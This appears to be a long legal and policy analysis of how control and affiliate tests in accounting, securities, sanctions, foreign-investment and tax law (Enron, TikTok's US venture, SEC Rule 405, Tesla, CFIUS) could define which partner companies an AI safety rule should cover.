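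Powers and colleagues, a committee of Enron's board, concluded that the original accounting was clearly wrong. They said Enron made the corrections because some structures had not met the conditions for staying off the balance sheet. According to Hart Energy, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, said that Enron had apparently not given the audit team critical information about Chewco. Andersen had been closely involved in structuring the deals, and billed $5.7 million for advice on Chewco and Fastow's partnerships.

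PetSmart and the Sun Capital funds relied on the wording of their thresholds. But Enron falsely reported that it was outside its threshold, and investors had no way to check for four years, so the case is evidence about concealment as well as thresholds. Still, the 3 percent rule made the arrangement worth attempting, because if Chewco had met both conditions, Enron could legitimately have kept JEDI's debt off its balance sheet, however much of JEDI's risk it bore.

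In 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting standards, replaced the 3 percent rule with Interpretation No. 46. It revised the interpretation that December as FIN 46(R). The new rules apply to variable interest entities, which are mainly entities that have too little equity to finance themselves without further support or whose shareholders lack the usual powers and risks of ownership. FIN 46(R) included a rebuttable presumption that equity below 10 percent of an entity's assets was too little. A company had to consolidate such an entity, even without owning shares in it, if it bore most of the expected losses or, when nobody did, if it received most of the expected gains.

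That version still set a numerical threshold, so a company that bore 55 percent of the expected losses could fall below half by selling some of that risk to an outsider. In 2009 the Board replaced this calculation with a test of power and economic exposure. A company must now consolidate a variable interest entity if it has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and could also absorb losses or receive benefits significant to the entity.

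The change makes it harder to avoid the rule by adjusting a percentage, but it requires accountants to decide which activities matter most and who directs them. Congress had already made a similar change for banks in 1970, when it added a controlling-influence test to a percentage threshold.

The accounting test, which looks at power and economic exposure, could be adapted to an AI developer and its partner. If the developer owns no shares in the partner but decides when the partner releases models and receives most of the profits, no ownership threshold would cover the partner, but the adapted test probably would. A safety rule might drop the requirement of economic exposure, because a developer that can order a dangerous release should not escape the rule by giving up the profits.

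### TikTok's US joint venture

In 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. Lawmakers feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok, a short-video app owned by the Beijing-based company ByteDance, to collect Americans' data or spread propaganda. The Act bars app stores and hosting companies from distributing ByteDance's apps in the United States unless ByteDance carries out a "qualified divestiture".

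The President decides whether a sale qualifies. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) quotes the two conditions a sale must meet. After the sale, a foreign adversary must no longer control the app. The sale must also prevent any "operational relationship" between the app's US operations and former affiliates that a foreign adversary controls, including cooperation on running a content recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data.

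A company counts as controlled if persons based in a foreign adversary country own at least 20 percent of it, alone or together, directly or indirectly. The definition of control also covers a company subject to such a person's direction or control, so a stake below 20 percent is not a complete defence.

In January 2026 a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the US app. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX, the three managing investors, took 15 percent each, and eight other investors hold about 35 percent, according to CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban*. ByteDance holds more than any managing investor, but the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, says ByteDance has too few votes to change the board.

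ByteDance plainly chose its 19.9 percent stake to stay below the Act's ownership threshold, but Congress invited owners to do that by setting a numerical limit. If 19.9 percent is too much, Congress set the limit too high. The harder dispute is over the Act's separate ban on an operational relationship.

Two software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors Alphabet and Meta challenged the deal in the federal appeals court in Washington in March 2026. Their lawyer, Brendan Ballou, argues in *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) that ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the venture, which only retrains, tests and updates it on American users' data. On this view, the licence is cooperation that the Act forbids.

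The government's side relies on what the venture does with the algorithm. *TikTok seals deal for new U.S. joint venture to avoid ban* (2026), a Reuters report in Korea JoongAng Daily, relays TikTok's statement that the venture will retrain the algorithm on US data and keep it in Oracle's US cloud. Reuters had earlier reported from unnamed sources that ByteDance would hand control of the algorithm to the venture. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can own software and let another company run it.

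The answer probably depends on licence terms that the companies have not published. If ByteDance handed over one copy and the venture now develops it alone, the two may no longer cooperate much. If ByteDance supplies updates, approves changes or can withdraw the licence, the venture depends on ByteDance in a way that the share percentages do not show. A licence for AI model weights would raise the same questions, and a safety rule could settle them in advance by listing the licence terms that bring a partner within its scope.

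The petition cites other links besides the algorithm. It quotes TikTok's announcement that ByteDance's US subsidiaries will manage e-commerce, advertising and marketing. Relying partly on an anonymous former employee, it also alleges that the two sides share software, AI models and staff. No court had tested these allegations when the petitioners filed them.

Later press reports support part of this account. menow.fr's *TikTok vendu aux Américains* describes a Politico investigation from October 2026, which found that US employees still worked regularly with ByteDance's international teams on new features and content moderation, and used ByteDance's messaging software. The investigation presented no evidence that Chinese authorities had access to American users' data or directly controlled recommendations. In November, etailment's *TikTok Shop* (2026) cited a Business Insider report that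 the head of TikTok's US shopping operations reports to ByteDance's e-commerce chief, which supports the claim of continuing business ties but does not show who controls the algorithm.

The government has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the investors filed too late and lack standing because they have not suffered a sufficient injury of their own, according to MLex's *Trump administration moves to dismiss case over TikTok divestiture deal* (2026). The investors opposed the motion in June. If the government wins on either ground, the court will not decide whether the algorithm licence breaks the law. A drafter who bars operational relationships in an AI safety rule should therefore also specify who may enforce the bar.

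A separate 2022 Act bans from federal devices TikTok and any successor app that ByteDance "or an entity owned by ByteDance" develops or provides, but it does not say what percentage counts as ownership. In July 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that "owned" means a controlling stake, so federal employees could use the new version of TikTok. It reasoned that people do not ordinarily call a minor shareholder the owner of a company, that the 2024 Act permits foreign stakes below 20 percent, and that a minority shareholder could not overturn the venture's data protections.

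Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) objects that Congress could have written "controlled" and did not. The objection has some force, since the Supreme Court refused in *Dole Food* to treat control as a substitute for ownership. But the statute in *Dole Food* specified a majority of shares, while the 2022 Act leaves open how much ownership is enough. The Office acknowledged that comparing the two TikTok laws could, by itself, support either reading.

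The Office relied largely on a letter from the venture's own general counsel for its factual conclusion that ByteDance has no control. Its opinion does not discuss the algorithm licence or ByteDance's role in e-commerce and advertising, and the Office concedes that different facts could call its reading of "owned" into question. An AI safety regulator in the same position would need the power to inspect the licence and the companies' shared systems itself.

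## SEC Rule 405: the power to direct management and policies

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the sale of shares and other investments to the US public. Its Rule 405 defines an affiliate by control and sets no ownership threshold. *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (Laster, 2026), by a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, compared the tests of control in many American statutes. Laster found that the SEC's definition or a close variant was by far the most common, and that 25 states use it in their securities laws. California's frontier AI law defines affiliates in similar words.

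The definition grew out of the Securities Act of 1933, which requires a company to register its shares before offering them to the public. Registration means filing detailed information about the company's business. Congress extended this duty to people who control the company, because they could otherwise sell large blocks of its shares to buyers who knew little about it. Congress deliberately left "control" undefined. As Laster recounts, a House report explained that the concept did not depend on "a mathematical formula of 51 percent of voting power". The SEC used several definitions in its forms until 1948, when it adopted the present one.

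### The wording of the two definitions

*Definitions of terms* (2016), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a company's affiliate as any person that controls the company, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, whether directly or through intermediaries. "Person" includes companies. If a developer's parent also controls a second research company, the second company is the developer's affiliate even if the developer owns none of it. The OFAC and BIS rules would not cover that company, because they extend only from an owner to the entities it owns.

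Rule 405 defines control as the direct or indirect possession of the power "to direct or cause the direction" of a person's "management and policies". That power may come "through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise".

The word "possession" implies that an owner can have control without using it. A shareholder with 60 percent of the votes could replace the board, even if it has never interfered in the business. The foreign investment rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control* make this explicit with the words "whether or not exercised".

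The phrase "direct or indirect" covers power held through other people or companies. During the debate on the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, a congressman said the law should cover "the man who stands behind the scenes" and controls the person nominally in charge. A developer could not avoid the definition by placing its votes in a holding company or in the name of a trusted employee.

"Direct or cause the direction" covers both a person who gives the orders and someone who can make the board or chief executive give them. The phrase "management and policies" suggests the running of the company as a whole. Campbell (1976), in *Defining Control in Secondary Distributions*, gave the example of someone who runs a retailer's sales promotions and owns less than 1 percent of its shares. That person directs part of the company's management, but Rule 405 does not specify how much of it a person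 must direct to have control.

Veto rights raise the same difficulty. Suppose Alder can block the release of Birch's models but cannot order a release. *Affiliate Status Under SEC And Nasdaq Rules* (Wang, 2025) lists vetoes among the contractual rights that support a finding of control. Rule 405 does not specify which vetoes are enough for control, whereas the foreign-investment rules list particular decisions.

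"By contract" can cover someone who owns no shares, such as a lender who obtains the right to vote a majority shareholder's stock. Campbell thought ordinary loan terms, which typically restrict new borrowing and dividends, would not give a lender control. "Or otherwise" extends to family and business relationships. In *SEC v. Antoine Silver Mines* (1968), a federal court treated a father as controlling companies that his son wholly owned.

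A. A. Sommer, a securities lawyer who later became an SEC commissioner, suggested that even a large customer might have control if it could dictate a company's policies. By the same reasoning, a developer could control a partner through a licence for model weights or a contract for computing power. The partner's dependence probably would not be enough unless the developer could use it to decide how the partner runs its business.

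### The 10 percent rule of thumb

Rule 405 defines "affiliate" and "control" without a percentage, although some of its other definitions include one. A "majority-owned subsidiary" is one in which the parent has more than 50 percent of the votes, and a person's "associates" include most companies in which that person owns at least 10 percent of a class of shares.

Lawyers nevertheless often treat 10 percent ownership as a warning sign of control. Wang reports that in practice an officer, a director or an owner of 10 percent of the votes is typically assumed to be an affiliate unless the facts show otherwise. Campbell had inferred the figure from earlier decisions. The SEC had found control at 18 percent and a court had found none at 8 percent, while SEC staff had not objected to unregistered sales by holders of 6.7, 5.4 and 3.2 percent. He concluded that a holder of 10 percent or more ran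 some risk, but called this "a crude rule of thumb". Another commentator had put the warning level at 5 percent.

In a 1972 letter to American-Standard, which Wang quotes, the SEC's staff declined to turn the 10 percent figure into a rule and described being an officer, a director or a 10 percent owner as "one fact which must be taken into consideration". A passive investor with 12 percent might therefore not be an affiliate, while an investor with 4 percent and great influence over management might be. How widely the remaining shares are spread also matters, as it did for Alder's stake in Birch.

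Three decisions that Campbell discusses show which facts mattered at low levels of ownership.

| Decision | Stake | Other facts | Control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thompson Ross* (SEC, 1940) | 18% | President and largest shareholder; had managed the company for years; held proxies for more than half the shares | Yes |
| *United States v. Sherwood* (federal trial court, 1959) | 8% | Could not get a seat on the board; had fallen out with the man who dominated management | No |
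| *Pennaluna & Co. v. SEC* (federal appeals court, 1969) | Nominal | Neither an officer nor a director; had a significant relationship with the group in control | Yes |

In *Thompson Ross*, the president owned 18 percent of the shares, but proxies authorizing him to cast other shareholders' votes gave him a majority. Sherwood owned 8 percent and could not even free most of his shares for sale until the dominant manager agreed. In *Pennaluna*, the court found that a man with almost no shares had control because he belonged to the controlling group. No ownership threshold could produce all three results, because Sherwood lacked control despite owning a larger percentage than the man in *Pennaluna*.

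Campbell found a rough pattern in the cases based on three factors: a substantial ownership interest, a management position, and a personal or business relationship with those in charge. A shareholder with none of these was unlikely to have control, one factor created a substantial risk of a control finding, and two or more usually led to one. This gives a developer some guidance about a partner, although most of the decisions concerned individuals selling shares.

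### The uncertainty objection

The main objection to a control-in-fact test is that nobody can know the answer beforehand. A company must decide now whether a duty applies, but a regulator or judge may view the same facts differently years later. Sommer, whom Laster quotes, wrote in 1966 that the SEC's interpretations had produced "no mathematical standard, no slide rule computation". A lawyer had to consider the whole situation within the company and some of its history.

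Campbell proposed a narrower test, which some courts already used: whether the shareholder could get the company to register its shares. Congress had placed the duty on controlling people because they could obtain the information that registration required. A hired general manager might direct daily operations but be unable to make the company register, so Campbell thought it unfair to treat the manager as a controller.

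A safety rule could similarly make a developer responsible for a partner only if the developer can make that partner test its models before release. The developer could usually tell from its contracts and board seats whether it has that power. But this test would leave out an independent partner that had received the developer's weights and refused to test. The rule would also need to place a duty directly on that partner, or forbid the developer to hand over weights without a promise of testing.

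### Musk's control of Tesla

Delaware corporate law shows how the objection fares in practice. Its controlling-stockholder test, which is separate from Rule 405, determines when a shareholder owes fiduciary duties of loyalty and care to the company and its other owners. If a controlling shareholder has a personal interest in a deal, a court may require proof that the deal was fair. As under Rule 405, a shareholder with a minority of the votes can have control through other sources of power.

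Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, held about 22 percent of its votes when Tesla bought the solar company SolarCity in 2016. Musk was also SolarCity's chairman and largest shareholder, and some Tesla shareholders sued. In 2018 a judge refused to dismiss the case because it was "reasonably conceivable" that Musk controlled Tesla. After a trial, the judge ruled in 2022 that the purchase was fair even if Musk controlled Tesla, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld that result. The Delaware Court of Chancery later observed that the courts had not decided in any of the case's three opinions whether he controlled the company.

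Another shareholder, Richard Tornetta, challenged Musk's 2018 pay plan, which was worth up to $55.8 billion. In *Tornetta v. Musk*, McCormick (2024) ruled that "at least as to this transaction, Musk controlled Tesla". McCormick, who heads the Court of Chancery, gave less weight to Musk's 21.9 percent stake than to his influence over managers, directors and the negotiations. Musk had known the chair of the pay committee for 15 years. Tesla's general counsel, a main go-between in the negotiations, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. Musk also dictated the timetable and proposed the terms, and the committee did not meaningfully bargain against him.

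In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the cancellation of the pay plan. It decided only the remedy and expressly declined to rule on whether Musk was a controlling stockholder, according to Fenwick's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*. Stites & Harbison's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinstates Elon Musk’s 2018 Tesla Incentive Package* quotes the court as saying that the justices "have varying views of the liability determination". Nearly eight years after the first ruling, the courts had still not settled whether Musk controlled Tesla, although his stake and position were well known.

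In other Delaware cases too, the percentage of shares held did little to settle who had control. In *FrontFour* (2019), the Court of Chancery found after trial that two brothers with less than 15 percent between them had control, because they had founded the company, ran it daily and controlled the flow of information about a deal. In *Morton's* (2013), the same court dismissed a claim that a private equity firm had control with 27.7 percent of the shares and two of its executives on a ten-member board.

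Laster attributes much of the inconsistency to a split among Delaware judges. Since 2006, some had asked whether the shareholder controlled the board, looking mainly at votes and giving contracts little weight. Others had asked who controlled the company's conduct and had counted contracts, management roles and past behaviour. If Laster is right, part of the uncertainty came from disagreement about the test, which a clear definition could reduce, though disputes about the facts would remain.

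Laster decided some of these cases himself, and other scholars give a different history. Pollman and Will (2025) argue that Delaware courts came to put less weight on share ownership and so found control at ever smaller stakes. Fisch and Solomon (2025), in *Control and Its Discontents*, point out that the *Tornetta* court recognised that its ruling was new.

### Delaware's one-third floor

In March 2025 Delaware enacted SB 21, which set a minimum stake for minority control. A shareholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most of the board now needs at least one-third of the votes to count as controlling. The shareholder must also have authority over the company's management, and the two together must give power equivalent to a majority owner's. Musk's 21.9 percent would fall short, as would the 28.3 percent he could have reached under the pay plan.

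Thomas Rutledge, a Clearway Energy shareholder, challenged SB 21 in a suit over a $117 million asset purchase involving the company's controlling stockholder. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on February 27, 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC*. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144’s Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026), the court held that SB 21 did not take away the Court of Chancery's power to hear fiduciary claims and that the legislature could apply the law to earlier deals. Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* notes an exception for lawsuits already pending or completed by February 17, 2025. The court ruled on the legislature's power to pass the law, so the decision is not evidence that one-third is the right threshold.

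SB 21's new minimum gives certainty mainly to shareholders below it. A shareholder with 33 percent can run the company day to day and remain outside the definition, while one with 40 percent must still determine whether its role in management amounts to control. Shareholders therefore have a reason to stay below the minimum, as private equity firms did when they kept each fund below 80 percent. The shareholder with 33 percent could still be an affiliate under Rule 405, which SB 21 does not change.

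Delaware's takeover statute, by contrast, presumes that an owner of 20 percent of a company's voting stock has control unless the evidence shows otherwise. A shareholder with 25 percent may therefore be presumed to have control under that statute but own too little to be a minority controller under another Delaware statute.

A rebuttable presumption would suit an AI safety rule better than a minimum ownership threshold. The rule could presume control at 20 percent and let a regulator prove it below that level. A developer that owned 25 percent of a partner would then know that it had to comply or produce evidence that it lacked control. A developer that owned 15 percent would know that the regulator had to prove control, but it would risk such a finding if it took over the partner's management.

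### *Mints* and *Litasco*

British sanctions on Russia raised the question of how remote a power can be and still count as control. The sanctions extend to any company that a listed person controls or owns more than 50 percent of. A person controls a company if it is reasonable to expect that they could, if they chose, have its affairs run as they wished, by whatever means. President Vladimir Putin is on the list, and he might be able to impose his wishes on almost any Russian company.

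In *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust* (2023), two Russian banks sued members of the Mints family in London. Russia's central bank owned almost all of one bank, and the family argued that sanctions prevented the case from continuing. The Court of Appeal let it continue on other grounds. It also remarked that the sanctions rules had no exception for power held through political office, so Putin could be deemed to control everything in Russia.

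The High Court took a narrower view a few weeks later in *Litasco SA v Der Mond Oil and Gas Africa SA* (2023). Litasco, the Swiss trading arm of the Russian oil group Lukoil, claimed payment for oil. The buyer argued that it could not lawfully pay because Putin controlled Litasco. The judge rejected this, reasoning that the test covered influence a person already had over the company's affairs, not influence the person was merely in a position to acquire. He could depart from the remark in *Mints* because the Court of Appeal had not needed it to decide the case.

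If the broad reading were correct, a British company would have to treat every Russian business as sanctioned, even those with no known tie to the president. The British government issued guidance in November 2023 that it did not presume that a public official controlled a private company merely because the company was based in that official's country.

The word "possession" in Rule 405 leaves room for a similar dispute. A large cloud provider might be able to dictate an AI company's release dates by threatening to cut off its computing power, even if it has never tried and its contract gives it no such right. On a reading as broad as the one in *Mints*, the provider could be an affiliate of every customer that depends on it. A drafter can prevent this by requiring an existing right, position or relationship through which one company can direct the other. Unused rights would still count,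 but a power the company had yet to acquire would not.

Court decisions in Delaware and Britain support the uncertainty objection in hard cases. But they are weak evidence of how often hard cases arise, because parties rarely litigate when control is obvious, as it is when a developer holds 90 percent of a subsidiary's votes.

### Deterrence, standing and evidence

Defenders of a control test can reply that uncertainty discourages evasion. ByteDance could keep 19.9 percent of TikTok's US venture and know that its shareholding was below the 20 percent limit. Rule 405 sets no safe percentage, so an owner that wants to be safely outside its definition of control has to give up real influence, including board seats, vetoes and side agreements.

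The 10 percent rule of thumb offers modest support for this reply. Lawyers treat 10 percent as a warning sign even though the SEC's staff has called it only one fact among several, which suggests that vague law makes some investors avoid stakes that might count as control. This caution can also do harm. A developer might refuse a board seat at a partner because the seat might make it responsible for the partner's conduct, and so lose a chance to press for better testing.

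Uncertainty deters only companies that expect someone to challenge them. The challenger needs standing, the legal right to bring the question to a court or regulator, and enough evidence to prove control. Tornetta could sue because he was a Tesla shareholder. Although Tesla is a public company with extensive disclosures, McCormick still needed a five-day trial with 1,704 exhibits to settle the facts. According to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026), SB 21 also restricts shareholders' demands for a company's books and records, which may make it harder to gather evidence before suing.

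Someone worried about an untested AI model would usually be in a weaker position than Tornetta. A person who owns no shares in the developer or its partner probably cannot bring a shareholder's claim or inspect their contracts. The shareholders of a private AI company may themselves benefit from moving the work elsewhere. The TikTok investors' challenge may fail for lack of standing. An AI safety law that relies on a control test therefore needs an authority that can decide whether control exists and demand documents.

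Another SEC rule suggests a way to get the evidence to that authority. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclaimer of control* (1947) lets a company registering securities deny that control exists if the point is open to reasonable doubt, but requires it to state the material facts. A developer could likewise deny that a partner is its affiliate if it disclosed its shares, board seats, vetoes, licence terms and supply contracts. The regulator could then examine the arrangement before the partner released a model. The law would need penalties for leaving facts out, because the developer would choose what to report.

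## CFIUS: vetoes, important decisions and access to technology

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies, chaired by the Treasury Secretary, that reviews foreign investments in American businesses for risks to national security. It can attach conditions to a deal, and the President can block it.

Rule 405 does not specify how much of a company's management a person must direct to have control. The CFIUS regulations are more specific, because they list the decisions that matter and apply their definition of control to worked examples, many of which concern small stakes and vetoes.

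### Power over important matters

The definition in the eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* covers the power "to determine, direct, or decide important matters affecting an entity". That power may come from a majority or "dominant minority" of the votes, board seats, proxies, a special share, a contract, an arrangement between investors to act together, or other means. The regulation lists ten matters:

1. selling, leasing or pledging any of the company's principal assets, including intangible ones
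2. reorganising, merging or dissolving the company
3. closing, moving or substantially altering its production, operational or research facilities
4. major spending, new shares or debt, dividends, and the operating budget
5. choosing new lines of business
6. entering, ending or failing to perform significant contracts
7. policies on handling non-public technical, financial or other proprietary information
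8. appointing or dismissing officers and senior managers
9. appointing or dismissing employees with access to critical or other sensitive technology, or to classified government information
10. amending the company's founding documents on any of these matters

The list is open-ended, because the definition also covers "similarly important matters". Several items apply directly to AI development. An investor who can close a research facility can end the work done there. Significant contracts would include a licence for model weights or a long-term supply of computing power. Whoever sets the policy on proprietary information decides who may copy the weights. Power over staff with access to sensitive technology could extend to the researchers who test a model for dangerous capabilities. The list does not mention releasing a product, though that might count as a similarly important matter. An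 AI safety rule should name the decisions to train and release a model.

Control exists under this definition "whether or not exercised", as Rule 405 also implies. In one example from the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), which set out the current regulations, a foreign company buys all of a US company's shares and plans to keep its American directors. In another, the buyer takes 50 percent of the votes and agrees not to use them for ten years. CFIUS can review both deals.

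CFIUS can also count rights that an investor may acquire later. For a convertible loan or similar instrument, it considers how soon the instrument could convert, whether the investor can trigger the conversion, and whether the resulting rights can reasonably be determined in advance.

CFIUS can also act when an investor's rights change but its shareholding does not. In one example, a foreign company owns a non-controlling 10 percent of a US business, which later gives it the right to appoint the chief executive and the chief technical officer. CFIUS can review that change. An AI safety rule that tested for control only when a developer bought shares in another company would miss a similar side agreement signed a year later.

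### Small stakes that count as control

Four of the regulation's examples involve a foreign investor with a minority of the votes in a US business.

| Investor's stake | Other rights | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Right to end the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven directors, plus standard minority protections | No |
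| 20% | Two minority protections, under an irrevocable agreement to stay passive | No |

The two investors with control have the smallest stakes, so here too no ownership threshold could produce all the results.

The 9 percent investor cannot appoint or dismiss anyone. It can only block the dismissal of executives, yet the regulation treats it as having control. But the example also includes other, unspecified veto rights, so it does not prove that a veto on dismissals would be enough alone.

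The 13 percent investor holds only one of the seven board seats, so it cannot carry a decision alone. The 20 percent investor gave up its influence permanently, whereas the ten-year promise not to vote expires. An AI developer that wanted to hold 20 percent of a partner without becoming responsible for it would need a similarly permanent agreement.

Several investors can have control at the same time. In another pair of examples, a general partner holds 2 percent of an investment partnership and makes all its important decisions, while two limited partners hold 49 percent each. On those facts, only the general partner has control. If each limited partner can also veto major investments and choose the partnership's representatives on the boards of companies it invests in, all three have control.

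By the same reasoning, the Treasury Department treats both owners of an equally owned joint venture as controlling it if each can veto the listed matters. The definition therefore still works when a venture has no single controller. An AI safety rule could likewise place a duty on every owner with such a veto, though it would have to specify what each must do.

CFIUS also considers whether investors act together. Suppose an American owns 50 percent of a company and five unrelated foreign investors own 10 percent each. The five have control if they have even an informal arrangement to vote as a block, but not otherwise. Unlike OFAC's rule, this test does not group investors who have no arrangement with each other, but an informal arrangement may leave no written record.

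### Vetoes that only protect an investment

Minority investors often ask for vetoes because the majority could otherwise use the company for its own benefit. It might, for example, have the company buy overpriced services from another business it owns. The eCFR text lists six protections that do not in themselves give an investor control:

- blocking the sale or pledge of all or substantially all of the company's assets, or a voluntary bankruptcy or liquidation
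- blocking contracts between the company and its majority investors or their affiliates
- blocking guarantees by the company of those investors' or affiliates' debts
- buying more shares when the company issues them, to keep the same percentage
- blocking changes to the rights of the investor's own class of shares
- blocking amendments to the founding documents on any of these points

CFIUS decides case by case whether other protections are equally harmless. Whether a veto is harmless can depend on its scope. Alder's veto over the sale of all of Birch would be one of the six protections, but a veto over the sale of a single data centre or one model's weights would give Alder power over a "principal asset", which is on the list of important matters. The distinction is less clear at a start-up whose only valuable asset is one model, because selling its weights would mean selling substantially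 everything.

An AI safety rule would need its own list of vetoes that do not count as control. For example, a developer that licenses weights to a partner might keep the right to block the release of any model that fails a safety test. If that right counted as control, developers might avoid it. The rule could instead require the developer to use the veto when a model fails, without treating it as control over the rest of the partner's business.

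### Ten percent and passive investment

CFIUS exempts stakes of 10 percent or less, but only if the investor holds them "solely for the purpose of passive investment". Under the Treasury Department's strict definition, the investor must neither intend to exercise control nor hold any right that would give it control. It must have no purpose other than passive investment and do nothing inconsistent with that purpose. It must also have no board seat, no access to non-public technical information and no part in certain sensitive decisions.

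A foreign company that buys 7 percent of a US business on the open market, with no other rights or aims, is exempt. One that buys 5 percent and has the right to appoint one of eleven directors is not passive, and whether it has control depends on the other facts. An owner that stays below 10 percent is therefore not exempt if it negotiates influence by contract. Crossing 10 percent does not establish control either, as the examples at 13 and 20 percent show.

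During the 2020 rulemaking, some commenters objected that CFIUS set the bar for control too low and so discouraged foreign investment. The Treasury Department left the definition unchanged, replying that Congress had not told it to narrow the definition and that rewriting a well-established standard would not make deals more certain. This supports keeping a definition that investors already know, but it does not answer the objection that the definition deters harmless investment. A new AI safety rule would have no established definition to preserve.

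### Access without control

Before 2018, CFIUS could review an investment only if it might give a foreigner control. Congress extended its powers in the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018. CFIUS can now also review a "covered investment", in which a foreign investor acquires a stake without control but gains at least one of these rights:

- access to non-public technical information
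- a seat on the board, the right to nominate a director, or the right to attend board meetings as an observer
- a part in decisions about critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data, other than by voting its shares

The category applies only to US businesses that work with critical technology, perform certain functions for critical infrastructure, or hold sensitive personal data. Critical technologies are mainly weapons, nuclear equipment and other items under export controls, so a developer does not fall within the category just by training a large AI model. The regulations also exempt some investors from closely allied countries.

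No minimum percentage applies. In the Treasury Department's examples, an investor with 4 percent of a company that makes a critical technology is covered if it may send an observer to board meetings, or if the company must consult it about licensing the technology to others. Giving advice is enough because the regulations define involvement in a decision to include providing input and consulting with the person who decides.

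Technical information counts if it is not public and is necessary to design, develop, test or produce a critical technology. Non-public knowledge of how critical infrastructure works also counts, so a 4 percent investor that will see the source code of a major oil pipeline's control system is covered. A 5 percent investor that learns only that a company has finished a prototype is not covered, because the notice contains no technical details. Financial results do not count either. CFIUS has jurisdiction once the investor has been given access, even if the investor never looks at the material.

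A control test identifies who can decide what a company does, while an access test identifies who could acquire its technology. An observer has no vote, and a copy of the source code gives its holder no power over the company that wrote it, but the holder could use the code to build the technology or pass the code to someone else. A 4 percent investor with the source code therefore meets the access test but not the control test, while a majority shareholder who receives no technical information meets only the control test.

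An AI safety rule could build on the idea of access with a work-based test, which would cover any company that received the developer's model weights, research staff or computing power, regardless of who owns the company. A partner that trains the next version of a model would then be covered even if the developer had no vote, veto or board seat at the partner.

Access to technology alone does not bring a company within the CFIUS category, which requires an investment. The regulations define an investment as acquiring shares or a right to acquire them. In one example, a foreign company obtains a licence to manufacture armoured vehicles using an American company's technology. The licence does not give the foreign company control, and it is not a covered investment because no shares are acquired. A partner that licensed model weights without buying shares in the developer would also be outside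 CFIUS's definition, though export controls may still restrict the technology.

However, CFIUS can still review the purchase of a business that is sold separately from its company. The regulations treat a group of assets as a business if someone operates them as one. Buying a company's proprietary software counts as buying a business if the sale includes the customer lists, branding and internet presence, but not if the software is sold alone. A foreign company that acquires an entire vehicle-making operation, with its factories, technology and staff, also buys a business, even though it buys no shares.

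CFIUS's power to review a joint venture also depends on what each owner contributes. The deal is outside the control rules if a foreign company supplies money and staff while its American partner supplies only land and equipment that do not amount to a business. It is within them if the American company adds intellectual property and other intangible assets that make its whole contribution a business. For an AI joint venture, this suggests checking whether the developer contributed weights and researchers or only money.

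CFIUS's control rules do not apply when a foreign company arranges its own finance, builds a plant, hires staff, buys technology and incorporates a new subsidiary in the United States, because it has not acquired an existing US business. A safety rule modelled on these rules could miss a new AI company that hired a developer's researchers one at a time.

CFIUS can also review deals that the parties structure to evade review. In one example, a foreign company trying to avoid CFIUS gives money to a US citizen, who buys all of an American company's shares on the foreign company's behalf. CFIUS can still review the purchase. A similar provision for AI safety obligations would help against a developer that used a friendly owner to hide its stake, but the authority would have to prove what the parties intended.

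### Effective control in the 2025 tax law

The tax law of July 4, 2025, often called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, restricts tax credits for clean electricity, energy storage and some manufactured components when a "prohibited foreign entity" is involved. The IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2026) sets out the statute's tests. One group of prohibited entities, called specified foreign entities, includes companies on several US government lists, such as the list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States.

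The other group consists of "foreign-influenced" entities, which can include American companies. Under the statute, a company whose shares are not publicly traded is foreign-influenced if one specified foreign entity owns at least 25 percent of it, if several together own at least 40 percent, or if they hold at least 15 percent of its debt. It is also foreign-influenced if a specified foreign entity can directly appoint one of its covered officers.

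A company with no foreign owner or lender can also become foreign-influenced if, in the previous tax year, it paid a specified foreign entity under a contract that gives that entity "effective control" over a facility or production. Until the Treasury issues guidance, the statute defines effective control through a list of unrestricted contractual rights. These include the right to decide how much the company produces and when, to choose who may buy its output, and to restrict access to critical data, as well as the exclusive right to operate or maintain necessary equipment.

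The statute adds separate tests for licences of intellectual property. Most of them have a close counterpart in a licence for AI model weights.

| Licence term that counts as effective control | Counterpart for an AI developer and its partner |
|---|---|
| The licensor may direct how the licensee's facility or production unit operates | The developer directs how the partner trains or runs its models |
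| The licensor may limit the licensee's use of the intellectual property | The developer restricts what the partner may do with the weights |
| The licensor may choose the licensee's sources of components | The developer chooses the partner's supplier of chips |
| The licensor may require a service agreement lasting more than two years | The partner must rent the developer's computing power for three years |
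| The licensor does not supply all the know-how needed to produce independently | The partner cannot update the model without the developer's researchers |
| The licensor receives royalties after the tenth year | The developer receives a long-term share of the partner's revenue |

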